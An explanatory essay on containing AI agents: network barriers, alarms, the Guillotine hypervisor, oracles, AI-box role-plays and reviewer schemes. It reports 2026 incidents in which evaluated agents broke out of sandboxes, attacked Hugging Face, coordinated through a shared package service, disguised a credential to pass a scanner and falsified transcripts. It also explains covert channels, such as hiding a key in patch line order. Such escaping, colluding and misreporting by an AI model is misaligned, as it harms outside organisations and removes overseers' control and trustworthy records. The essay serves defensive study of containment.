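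Few organisations would tolerate this for long. Axelsson also groups his records into 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. At the same three false-alarm rates, the site would have one, ten or 100 false stops a day. If a person needs ten minutes to investigate each stop before restarting the agent, the real and false stops together would take half an hour, two hours or 17 hours a day. In the last case, staff would probably restart the agent without investigating, or switch the mechanism off. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before acting, which reduces needless responses but gives a real intruder more time.

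An automatic stop suits a tripwire because tripwires seldom sound without cause. Paging a person or temporarily restricting the agent, for example by lowering its rate limit, suits an anomaly alarm. The consequences of a stop also depend on the agent's work. Pausing a coding agent loses some time, but stopping an agent while it is moving a database or controlling machinery can cause damage.

| Response | Typical delay | Result of a false alarm | Main weakness |
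|---|---|---|---|
| Page to a person | Minutes to hours | A few minutes of staff time | The person may be slow, tired or persuaded |
| Automatic stop in software | Less than a second | Interrupted work | The agent may have taken control of the software |
| Physical disconnection | Seconds, if a machine does it | A longer interruption, with a visit to restart | Data that has left stays outside |

### Physical disconnection and the Guillotine proposal

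*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for physical stops. It proposes a new kind of hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, for AI models that might cause a global catastrophe. The design assumes that the model is trying to study the barrier and escape.

The model and the hypervisor run on separate processors. No wires connect the model's processors to the hypervisor's memory, which removes many of the channels that arise when programs share hardware. The model's processors also cannot reach a network card or disk directly. They must leave a request in a shared area of memory, and the hypervisor checks the request and carries it out if it is acceptable. The hypervisor can also pause the model, read its memory and set an alarm on any location there. A separate detector uses this information to determine whether the model is misbehaving.

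When the detector raises an alarm, an administrators' console moves the system to one of six levels of isolation:

| Level | Effect | How operators undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model works under the ordinary restrictions | Not applicable |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more records | By command |
| Severed | The model has no inputs or outputs, but stays switched on for examination | By command |
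| Offline | Switches cut the power and physically disconnect the cables | By reconnecting them |
| Decapitation | The mechanism damages the cables | By replacing them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment | By rebuilding |

The middle levels make a false alarm less disruptive. Under "severed", the model can't affect anything outside, and staff can examine its memory to see what it was doing. "Offline" is safer if the hypervisor may have failed, but cutting the power erases the working memory that investigators would want to read.

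Seven administrators share control of the console. Any three can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to relax it. The hypervisor by itself can tighten the isolation but not relax it. Mickens and colleagues intend these rules to favour safety and to withstand a model that has manipulated some of the administrators. The numbers suit this purpose because a model would need to win over five administrators either to have its isolation relaxed or to prevent the others from tightening it. The drawback is that three mistaken or malicious administrators can shut down the system, and three absent ones can delay its return after a shutdown.

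The console and the hypervisor also send each other regular signals. The system goes offline if either stops receiving them or if the hypervisor detects an error in its own operation. Guillotine therefore fails closed, unlike a detector that only observes passing traffic. An agent gains nothing by cutting the connection to the console, but a faulty cable would also shut down the model.

Guillotine exists only as a design, and it needs special processors that nobody has built. It also leaves open the hardest part, which is how to detect an escape attempt. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and include it in the trusted base, though they suggest several methods it might use, some of which examine the model's internal calculations. If the detector misses an escape attempt and no administrator notices it, the switches never operate. If it gives many false alarms, the administrators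 will face the same pressure as Axelsson's security officer to ignore it. Mickens and colleagues name finance, healthcare and military systems as places where a misbehaving model is especially dangerous. The pressure to ignore alarms would be greatest there, because a sudden shutdown may also cause financial losses or deaths.

The switches also need maintenance. Mickens and colleagues want regulators to inspect them and the hardware in person, in case a model has persuaded a technician to add equipment. A company with an ordinary coding agent could adopt a modest version of this idea by putting a relay on the network cable. The relay would open and cut the connection when the proxy reports that a tripwire has fired, or when the proxy's regular signal stops, and only a person standing next to it could close it. The operators would have to test the relay regularly, since years might pass before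 the first real alarm.

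## Permitted answers and the people who read them

Operators can disconnect an agent from the network, but blocking its intended output would make it useless. Someone eventually reads the coding agent's patch and adds it to the company's software, however many barriers surround the agent. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises his view that an AI must interact with the world to be useful, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. Several researchers have therefore tried to design outputs so narrow that even a hostile system could do little with them.

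### Oracles

An oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists precautions from that paper and a related one by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, including physical isolation, limits on what the AI and people can send each other, regular resets of the AI's memory, and a simulated world in which a hostile AI might reveal its intentions early.

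Even with these precautions, an oracle might use its answers to gain freedom. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) cites the 2012 paper for several ways this could happen. The oracle could feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its supervisors, or give answers that gradually change the world until somebody releases it.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a confinement protocol that he said might delay harm from a superintelligence. It permits only "safe questions", which people could answer themselves given enough time, and a group of experts can review each question first. In his example, a scientist has two possible cancer cures that seem equally likely to work and would each take three years to test. The AI tells the scientist which to test first in a one-bit answer.

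If exactly one of the cures works, a scientist who chooses by coin toss loses 18 months on average. A hostile AI that always names the wrong cure raises the loss to three years, so the protocol limits the harm, provided both cures are safe to test. But few useful questions have two equally likely answers that people could find without the AI, and operators who benefited from the answers would be tempted to relax the rule.

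Bostrom was also sceptical of confinement. According to John Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom distinguishes physical containment from informational containment, which restricts what the AI learns and sends. In the extreme form of the latter, the AI can only answer "yes" or "no" through a text terminal. Bostrom accepts that an AI would struggle to trick people this way, but argues that any contact with a person still compromises the isolation, because people can be manipulated.

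### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and values its own release above everything else, and at least one of its possible outputs would lead to that release. It will choose that output if it can. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can therefore choose only from a list of answers that people have checked in advance. A few lines of code can enforce this message allowlist.

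An answer from a list of m items conveys at most log₂ m bits. The table compares several outputs by how many answers an agent would need to transmit the 256-bit key.

| Output | Possible messages | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed to convey the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 256 |
| One of 26 companies | 26 | 4.7 | 55 |
| One of 32 listed answers | 32 | 5 | 52 |
| One of 1,024 listed answers | 1,024 | 10 | 26 |
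| A prediction written as a 64-bit number | 2⁶⁴ | 64 | 4 |
| A patch of four kilobytes | 2³²⁰⁰⁰ | 32,000 | 1, with room for 124 more keys |

These figures count only the content of the answer. If the oracle may also decline to answer, a yes-or-no question has three possible outcomes, and the response can convey up to 1.58 bits. If the oracle can choose when to answer, it also has a timing channel, which operators can close by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

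People cannot check every item on a very long list of permitted answers. For general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. Nobody knows that length, and it depends on what the readers plan to do with the answer. If a company has decided to shut down a power station whenever the oracle answers "yes", a one-bit answer is enough to cause a blackout.

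Short answers can also be dangerous when combined. Suppose operators believe that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can verify the first half before they ask for the second, Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem. Otherwise each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message, because the 32 possible short answers can all be safe individually without all 1,024 pairs being safe. A single oracle could do the same across several questions, so its goal must be limited to the reward for its next answer. This safeguard depends on the oracle's goal, unlike the list of permitted answers, which restricts each answer regardless of that goal.

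The low-bandwidth oracle can also make its own predictions come true. If it names a company whose shares will rise, investors may buy them and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone reads it. For some other questions, people can compare the oracle's answer with an alternative. For example, to find the most promising research project on a list, they could fund both the oracle's choice and a randomly selected project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice performed.

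### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The "counterfactual oracle" of Armstrong and O'Rourke removes the oracle's reason to manipulate its readers without restricting the length of its answers. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward, and people then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic program then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for how closely its answer matches.

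Let F be the quantity to predict, o the oracle's answer, and E the event that the system hides the answer. One suitable reward is −(F − o)² when E happens and zero otherwise. The expected reward is then

−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (o − E(F | E))²],

where P(E) is the probability of hiding the answer, Var is the variance and E(F | E) is the average value of F when nobody reads the answer. The oracle cannot change F through an unread answer, so only the last squared term depends on o. That term is smallest, at zero, when o equals E(F | E). The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its prediction.

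Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read the predictions. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions could have predicted 10.5, which would have come true because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

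Predictions of this kind are well suited to questions about future dangers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask such questions want the warnings to prevent those dangers. It also describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the oracle's planning model, so operators need not hide any real ones. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the original design as a causal diagram. The actual state of the world does not affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change the world through its answers.

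The design works only if the automatic program can measure the outcome and resist manipulation. If operators ask whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. They must also not ask a second oracle the same question after the system hides the first one's answer, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer.

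More fundamentally, the guarantee holds only if the oracle has no goal other than this reward. If training has given it another goal, the design does not stop it from pursuing that goal through an answer of any length. The counterfactual oracle therefore does not provide the kind of containment that a checked list of answers does, which limits what an agent can do regardless of its goals.

### A patch compared with a yes or no

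A four-kilobyte patch has room for far more than the key. An agent that has to write plausible code cannot choose every character freely, but it can spread the key over several patches. If it can hide one bit in every 100 characters, a 4,000-character patch carries 40 bits, and seven patches carry the whole key.

A person reads a yes-or-no answer and decides what to do, but once a reviewer accepts a patch, computers run it repeatedly with whatever access the company's software has. Even if the coding agent has no route to the server with the weights, a program containing its patch might have one. A few kilobytes of code can also fetch more code or run for years, so limiting the patch's size does not usefully limit its effects.

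Operators could turn some coding tasks into low-bandwidth questions. If people write 32 candidate fixes for a fault and the agent picks one, its choice conveys five bits, and it cannot introduce code of its own. But people would then do most of the work they wanted the agent to do.

### The AI-box role-plays

If the person who reads the answers can also release the AI, persuasion may be the AI's easiest way out. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) list social engineering (manipulating people), along with information leaks and cyberattacks, as threats from inside a container.

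In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, tried to demonstrate this threat in response to people who could not imagine any words that would make them release an AI. In a text chat, Yudkowsky played the AI and another person played a gatekeeper with the power to free it. He promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 for holding out in the first game and $20 in the second, but he persuaded the gatekeeper to release him both times.

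The players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky later wrote fuller rules, under which the gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but may refuse to free the AI for any reason, or drop out of character. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily. Neither player may reveal the conversation without the other's consent.

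Yudkowsky describes three further games in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, having won three of five games overall. According to the AI Alignment Forum, Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, and persuaded many but not all of them. A player called Tuxedage lost two games as the AI, one of which lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Tuxedage later reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

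These results, which Yudkowsky called anecdotal, show very little about how often persuasion would work. The players chose one another, and most of the conversations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell why the gatekeepers gave in. Some might have wanted to publicise the danger of AI. Even if Yudkowsky's five games were a random sample, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

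The games also differ from real confinement in ways that make escape both easier and harder. The gatekeepers knew that no AI would escape, which made it easier to give in. But the person playing the AI had only human abilities and usually a few hours, while a real system might have years. If the reports are honest, the wins refute the claim that nobody who has resolved to refuse can be persuaded. Publishing an account of a game has not settled the argument either. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes one game, and a reader replied that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did. Yudkowsky had predicted this reaction and gave it as a reason for secrecy.

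The rules of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment exclude the case most relevant to a coding agent. The AI player does not win if the gatekeeper only accepts a design for a machine that would free the AI. A harmful patch works the same way, because the reviewer who accepts it intends only to fix a fault. Yudkowsky suggested allowing such hidden traps as a variant for future games.

### Approval by several people

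In the role-play, one person can free the AI and must keep talking to it. A company can change both conditions. The people who review the coding agent's patches don't need control over its network connections. The operators can also remove the agent's explanations from its patches and send it no replies, so it has little chance to persuade anyone except through the code and its comments.

The company can also require several reviewers to agree. As with layered filters, extra reviewers add much less protection if their mistakes have a shared cause, and all of them may miss the same well-hidden flaw. Extra reviewers also delay good patches. If each of three reviewers independently rejects 5% of good patches by mistake, 14% of good patches will fail to get all three approvals.

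Operators can make reviewers' mistakes more independent by having them judge separately and by choosing them only after the agent has submitted its patch, so that it cannot write for a particular reader. Several reviewers protect better against bribery, threats and personal persuasion, which have to succeed with each person, than against a flaw that none of them has the skill to find. Turchin (2021) recommends several levels of defence, modelled on the safety engineering of nuclear power stations. Turchin considers confinement a poor solution by itself but thinks it could stop some treacherous AI systems as an additional measure.

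Bostrom has suggested a similar rule for oracles. Several oracles with slightly different code and information would answer the same question, and a simple program would show people the answer only if all of them agreed. This is practical for yes-or-no answers, but it would block nearly every software patch, because two honest programmers seldom write identical code.

### Fixed tests and machine-checked answers

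Flattery and threats have no effect on a program that applies a fixed test. For the coding agent, the obvious test is to run each patch on prepared examples in a sealed machine and reject any patch that gives a wrong result. But tests cover only the cases that somebody chose. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and code that passes a million tests may still misbehave on an untested input.

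A mathematical proof can cover every input. The operators write a specification of what the code must do, the agent supplies the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small checking program verifies each step. A false claim has no valid proof, so an agent's intelligence doesn't help it deceive a correct checker. The checker and the specification become part of the trusted base. The specification is harder to get right, as shown by Moon and Varshney's rule that checked nothing.

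Proofs restrict the agent's output most when people need only the verdict. To find out whether a theorem is true, operators can keep the proof inside the barrier and release only "proved" or "not proved", which conveys one bit. Some other questions have only one correct answer. If operators ask for the prime factors of a large number, a short program can check that each factor is prime and that their product is the original number, then list them in ascending order. Every whole number above one has exactly one such list, so the agent can choose only whether to answer. That choice adds at most one bit, though the list may be thousands of bits long.

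A patch always leaves the agent more freedom, because many different programs meet the same specification. If a long patch contains 256 pairs of lines that work equally well in either order, the agent can encode the key in the order of the pairs, and the proof will still be valid. A formatting program could put those lines into a standard order, but the operators would also have to find every other choice that doesn't affect whether the patch meets the specification, such as variable names.

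## The 2026 AI evaluations in which network barriers failed

In 2026, AI agents being evaluated for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into real organisations' computers from test networks that were supposed to be closed. The evaluations measured how well a model can attack computers, so the developers had switched off the safeguards that stop their released models from doing this and relied on the network to contain the attacks. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier to reach the internet, while in the Anthropic and Google evaluations somebody had left the connection open.

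### A package service that became a message board

The most serious case was an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data sets. Two accounts of it appeared on 26 August 2026, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published. For the latter, two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly by having AI agents read them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, and they did not try to verify OpenAI's report.

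OpenAI's network resembled the one in the running example. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents could install software from a shared internal package service, which could fetch packages from public sites.

The failures began when agents had tasks they could not complete. On 8 May, an agent in training needed documents from the internet and tried to make the package service fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking others to upload a file it was missing. More agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for the service that also let them write to it, so they did not have to exploit any flaw.

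By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them use the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time. But in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

### The alert of 27 June and the rebuilt service

On 26 June, agents in the ExploitGym evaluation used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the package service. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The next day, a monitoring tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network for open services. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff still advised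 that the run did not need to be stopped.

It continued for another week, until the agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. This time the responders found the unauthorised administrator and took the service offline. They started a replacement early on 6 July, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

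The repairs worked at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July failed. But just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the replacement started, agents used it to reach a public website. Later that day they began leaving messages again, using a different encoding. METR found that leaving a message now required only the ordinary permission to install packages, and that the service's makers had not designed it to keep users' activity separate. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the service still had an outside connection and kept traces of one agent's activity where other agents could find them.

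On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead. This fixed filter worked even though the agent controlled the whole machine, because the filter was outside that machine. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, since the agent had an easier way out and may have made little effort to defeat the filter.

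### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluations that began on 8 July. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them used the main message board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model trained for persistence. The internal model did most of the damage.

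Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of solving them, and a network barrier should hold whatever their motive. OpenAI concluded that they wanted to find solutions online, whereas METR's investigators thought they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

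On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public data set and posted them on the board. Early the next day, an agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose private information, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 server processes and copied four private code repositories. According to Redwood Research, 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was growing, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

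Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about its own systems.

### Test environments left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found six evaluation runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations in total. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew, so the models didn't have to bypass any barrier to get online.

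In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search. It also revised its July explanation, which had attributed the attacks mainly to the models' belief that everything they encountered was simulated. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

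Google's models had the same problem in May, when Gemini broke into three companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the other two. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported Google's statement that the model stopped once it determined the companies were real, that it did no damage, and that this was not a case of misalignment. Google has published no technical report. As Raftari (2026) points out in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Gemini stopped only after gaining access, so this behaviour cannot replace a barrier.

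OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also exploited a real website through the same misconfiguration. Irregular, the evaluator, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks whether a fictional name is already in use, but had missed a little-known domain. Such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

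The error may have gone beyond a single wrong setting. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, and that evaluations of this kind typically have internet access. If so, an engineer inspecting the network would have needed a written statement of what each test allowed to know that the connection was a mistake.

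### An hour's search and an escape on request

Two other cases show that recent models can defeat a barrier when they try. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave it a public competition task, improving the training of a small language model, and told it to post its results only in the company's chat system. But the competition's instructions were to post results on a public website, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model searched for a flaw, found one after an hour and posted its results.

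Earlier models had given up at this point, so a half-hour test would have recorded the sandbox as secure. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but several competitors had already read it and used its method. In another task, a scanner blocked the same model because it detected a credential in the model's output. The model disguised the credential, openly stating that it was doing so to get past the scanner, and continued.

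The other case appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April. During a test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox could reach only a few chosen services. The model gained broad internet access in several steps and sent the message, then took further actions that nobody had requested. Because the model was told to escape, its escape is evidence of its ability rather than its inclination.

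### Five causes

| Case | Onward reach | Software flaw | Wrong setting | Shared writable state | Slow response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July | Yes | Yes | Partly: one credential let every agent write | Yes | Yes |
| Irregular's tests of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models | No | No | Yes | No | Yes: most came to light months later |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | No | Not reported |
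| Claude Mythos Preview | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | No | Not applicable: a requested escape |

"Onward reach" means that a service the agent could use had connections the agent lacked. "Shared writable state" means anything one agent can change and another can read. Several causes combined in the OpenAI case, so removing one might have changed the outcome.

### Removing the package service's outside connection

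The most effective single change at OpenAI would probably have been to fill the package service on a schedule and use a network filter to block every connection the service tried to open. Even as administrators of the service, the agents would then have had no way out through it. The filter would have needed to be outside the service, because the agents gained enough control to change its settings.

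The drawback would have been the usual delays over missing packages. OpenAI accepted a larger drawback once it understood the attack. On 20 July it denied all outbound access to agents in that environment, and it then removed the package service from it.

Besides the package service, some of OpenAI's agents were permitted to read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. On 26 May, agents used that cache and credentials they had found online to create files on Hugging Face's site, and then to create a relay program that let them reach other sites. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack. A fixed rule that let the cache retrieve listed pages but not log in anywhere would have stopped the May activity, but it would also have blocked any research that needed an account.

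On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create new entry points from the internet into part of OpenAI's cloud network. No rule about the package service would have covered this. In a cloud data centre, software controls the network's layout, so agents must also be kept from accessing the accounts that can change it.

### Containing the effects of software flaws

An operator cannot block an unknown flaw, but can make sure that one flaw is not enough to get past the network barrier. OpenAI's package service was a general-purpose product with many functions that the agents did not need. A program that only serves files from a fixed list would have had far fewer places for a flaw, though staff would have had to build and maintain it.

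After the long-running model left its sandbox, a separate filter at the edge of the network could have blocked its connection to the public website. But programmers share code on that site, and many coding agents need access to it. The operators would have had to block the site entirely or use a more complicated filter that allowed downloads and refused uploads.

On 19 July, agents took control of one of OpenAI's machines through a recent but already public flaw in its operating system. Installing updates promptly would have fixed the flaw, but it would also have interrupted whatever the machines were running.

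### Checking that a closed network is closed

The Irregular tests lacked a simple check. Before each run, a program inside the test environment could have tried to reach several outside addresses and cancelled the run if any answered. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a check of a few seconds would have added almost no time. A check at the start can miss a route it does not try, and somebody may change a setting later. Raftari therefore argues that operators should keep verifying the boundary while the agent is working.

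They could do this with a tripwire on any connection to a public address, since a closed network should have none. An alarm on suspicious behaviour would work much worse, because the agents' job was to attack computers. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of its legitimate test activity. If one run in 10,000 involves a real target, an alarm that wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one.

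Anthropic's later search shows how much harder it is to find these connections in transcripts than with a filter at the edge of the network. Transcripts can mention web addresses for many innocent reasons, whereas the filter records only attempts to connect. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The only incidents Anthropic identified as that severe were the four already known, which involved seven runs.

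The bigger drawback of a closed network is that it makes evaluations less realistic. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. Saved copies of websites would partly meet this need, but an agent limited to them could not download a new tool or interact with a live service.

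### Separating the agents from one another

OpenAI intended its agents to work alone, but they worked together. METR judged that they did things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it had run for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for others, and one agent issued hundreds of assignments.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a protected signing key and working code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Evaluating one agent at a time would not have revealed this risk. Raftari observes that the service supplied packages, was a target for attack and served as the agents' shared memory.

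Making the service read-only would have prevented the May notes, but not necessarily the July notes, which required only permission to install packages. Giving each agent a fixed copy of the packages and erasing everything else when its run ends would be more reliable. Separate copies for tens of thousands of agents would take up a lot of storage, but many agents could instead share one unchangeable copy, as long as they couldn't see any record of each other's requests. Either way, an agent couldn't add a package during its run.

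Separating the agents from each other would probably have made the attack slower and smaller rather than preventing it. Two agents independently took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials. But with separation, a credential found by one agent would not have reached hundreds of others.

### Stopping before anyone has understood the alarm

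The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the responders correctly identified its source. An automatic rule could have paused the evaluation as soon as the scan began. Agents in a hacking evaluation constantly scan their simulated targets but have no reason to scan the surrounding research network, so a rule limited to that network should rarely have caused a needless stop. Each stop would still have delayed an expensive evaluation.

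However, a pause in June would have prevented the attack only if staff had used it to find and remove the outside connection. OpenAI did stop the evaluation's package service on 5 July, repaired it and resumed two days later. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when its agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and found that the training rewards had reinforced this kind of behaviour.

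In July, responders also acted slowly compared with the agents. The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. In between, agents took full control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. An automatic stop within a minute of the alert would have come before both events.

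Britain's AI Security Institute responded faster in a separate case. It had deliberately given agents internet access for an evaluation that started on 25 July, and some of them went beyond what it had authorised. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and that staff contained the activity within about an hour. By then the agents had been running for three days. Because they were allowed to use the internet, most of their connections were permitted, and only the unusual transfers stood out.

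### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Many of OpenAI's remedies are fixed rules. It is limiting its research machines' outbound traffic to approved destinations. It prohibits high-risk agents from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for particular tasks. One layer of network controls surrounds each sandbox, and a second, independent layer surrounds the wider group of machines. Further controls are meant to stop agents, or services they have taken over, from changing the network's boundaries. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine.

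OpenAI is also adding several kinds of detection, including decoy tripwires, alarms on data volume, and programs that regularly test whether the controls work. Decoys suit agents like these, which tried many of the credentials they found. Volume alarms would have helped less, because the credentials that let the agents into Hugging Face contained very little data. The agents did move a private 731-megabyte file, but only on 12 July, after they had broken in.

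Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for its own staff and for outside evaluators. By default, an evaluation has no internet access and can connect only to the service that runs the model, and staff must verify this before every evaluation. Evaluators should also confirm that each task is solvable, which removes one reason to attack the barrier, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look for solutions outside the test environment. Checking this takes work because it is often hard to show that a weakness in a program cannot be exploited. Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

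Both companies have added learned monitors. Anthropic's new classifier blocks an action if the model appears to be escaping from its test environment, then ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI is extending a system in which one model monitors other models' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover all agents that use tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds, which would add a fixed rule as a backup to the learned monitor.

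OpenAI says that if this monitor had been running in July, it would have paged the company's security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating, and METR found that they made little effort to disguise their reasoning. They tried much harder to falsify the record of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see.

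But OpenAI made this claim about an incident it already understood, and another agent may reason differently. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, they missed the malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A filter that refused connections to the public registry would have blocked the upload whatever the model had written. A day's warning would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had acted on it, and in June they had two weeks to act.

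## Does the agent's intelligence matter? The argument premise by premise

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a software flaw, a shared credential and a package service that could reach the internet. They did not overcome any physical or mathematical limit. A defender of fixed rules can therefore argue that a better-built barrier would hold even an agent far more capable than its builders. The argument has six premises:

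1. Some limits apply to every agent, however intelligent.
2. Every effect the agent can have passes through the barrier.
3. The barrier as built and configured is the one that people checked.
4. Whatever the barrier lets through cannot do the forbidden harm.
5. People keep the barrier shut and act on its alarms.
6. The agent stays useful enough that nobody removes the barrier.

If all six premises are true, the agent cannot do the harm. None of them requires the agent to be honest or unintelligent. But a more intelligent agent might make some of them false, and most of the disagreement is about which ones.

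### Limits that apply to every agent

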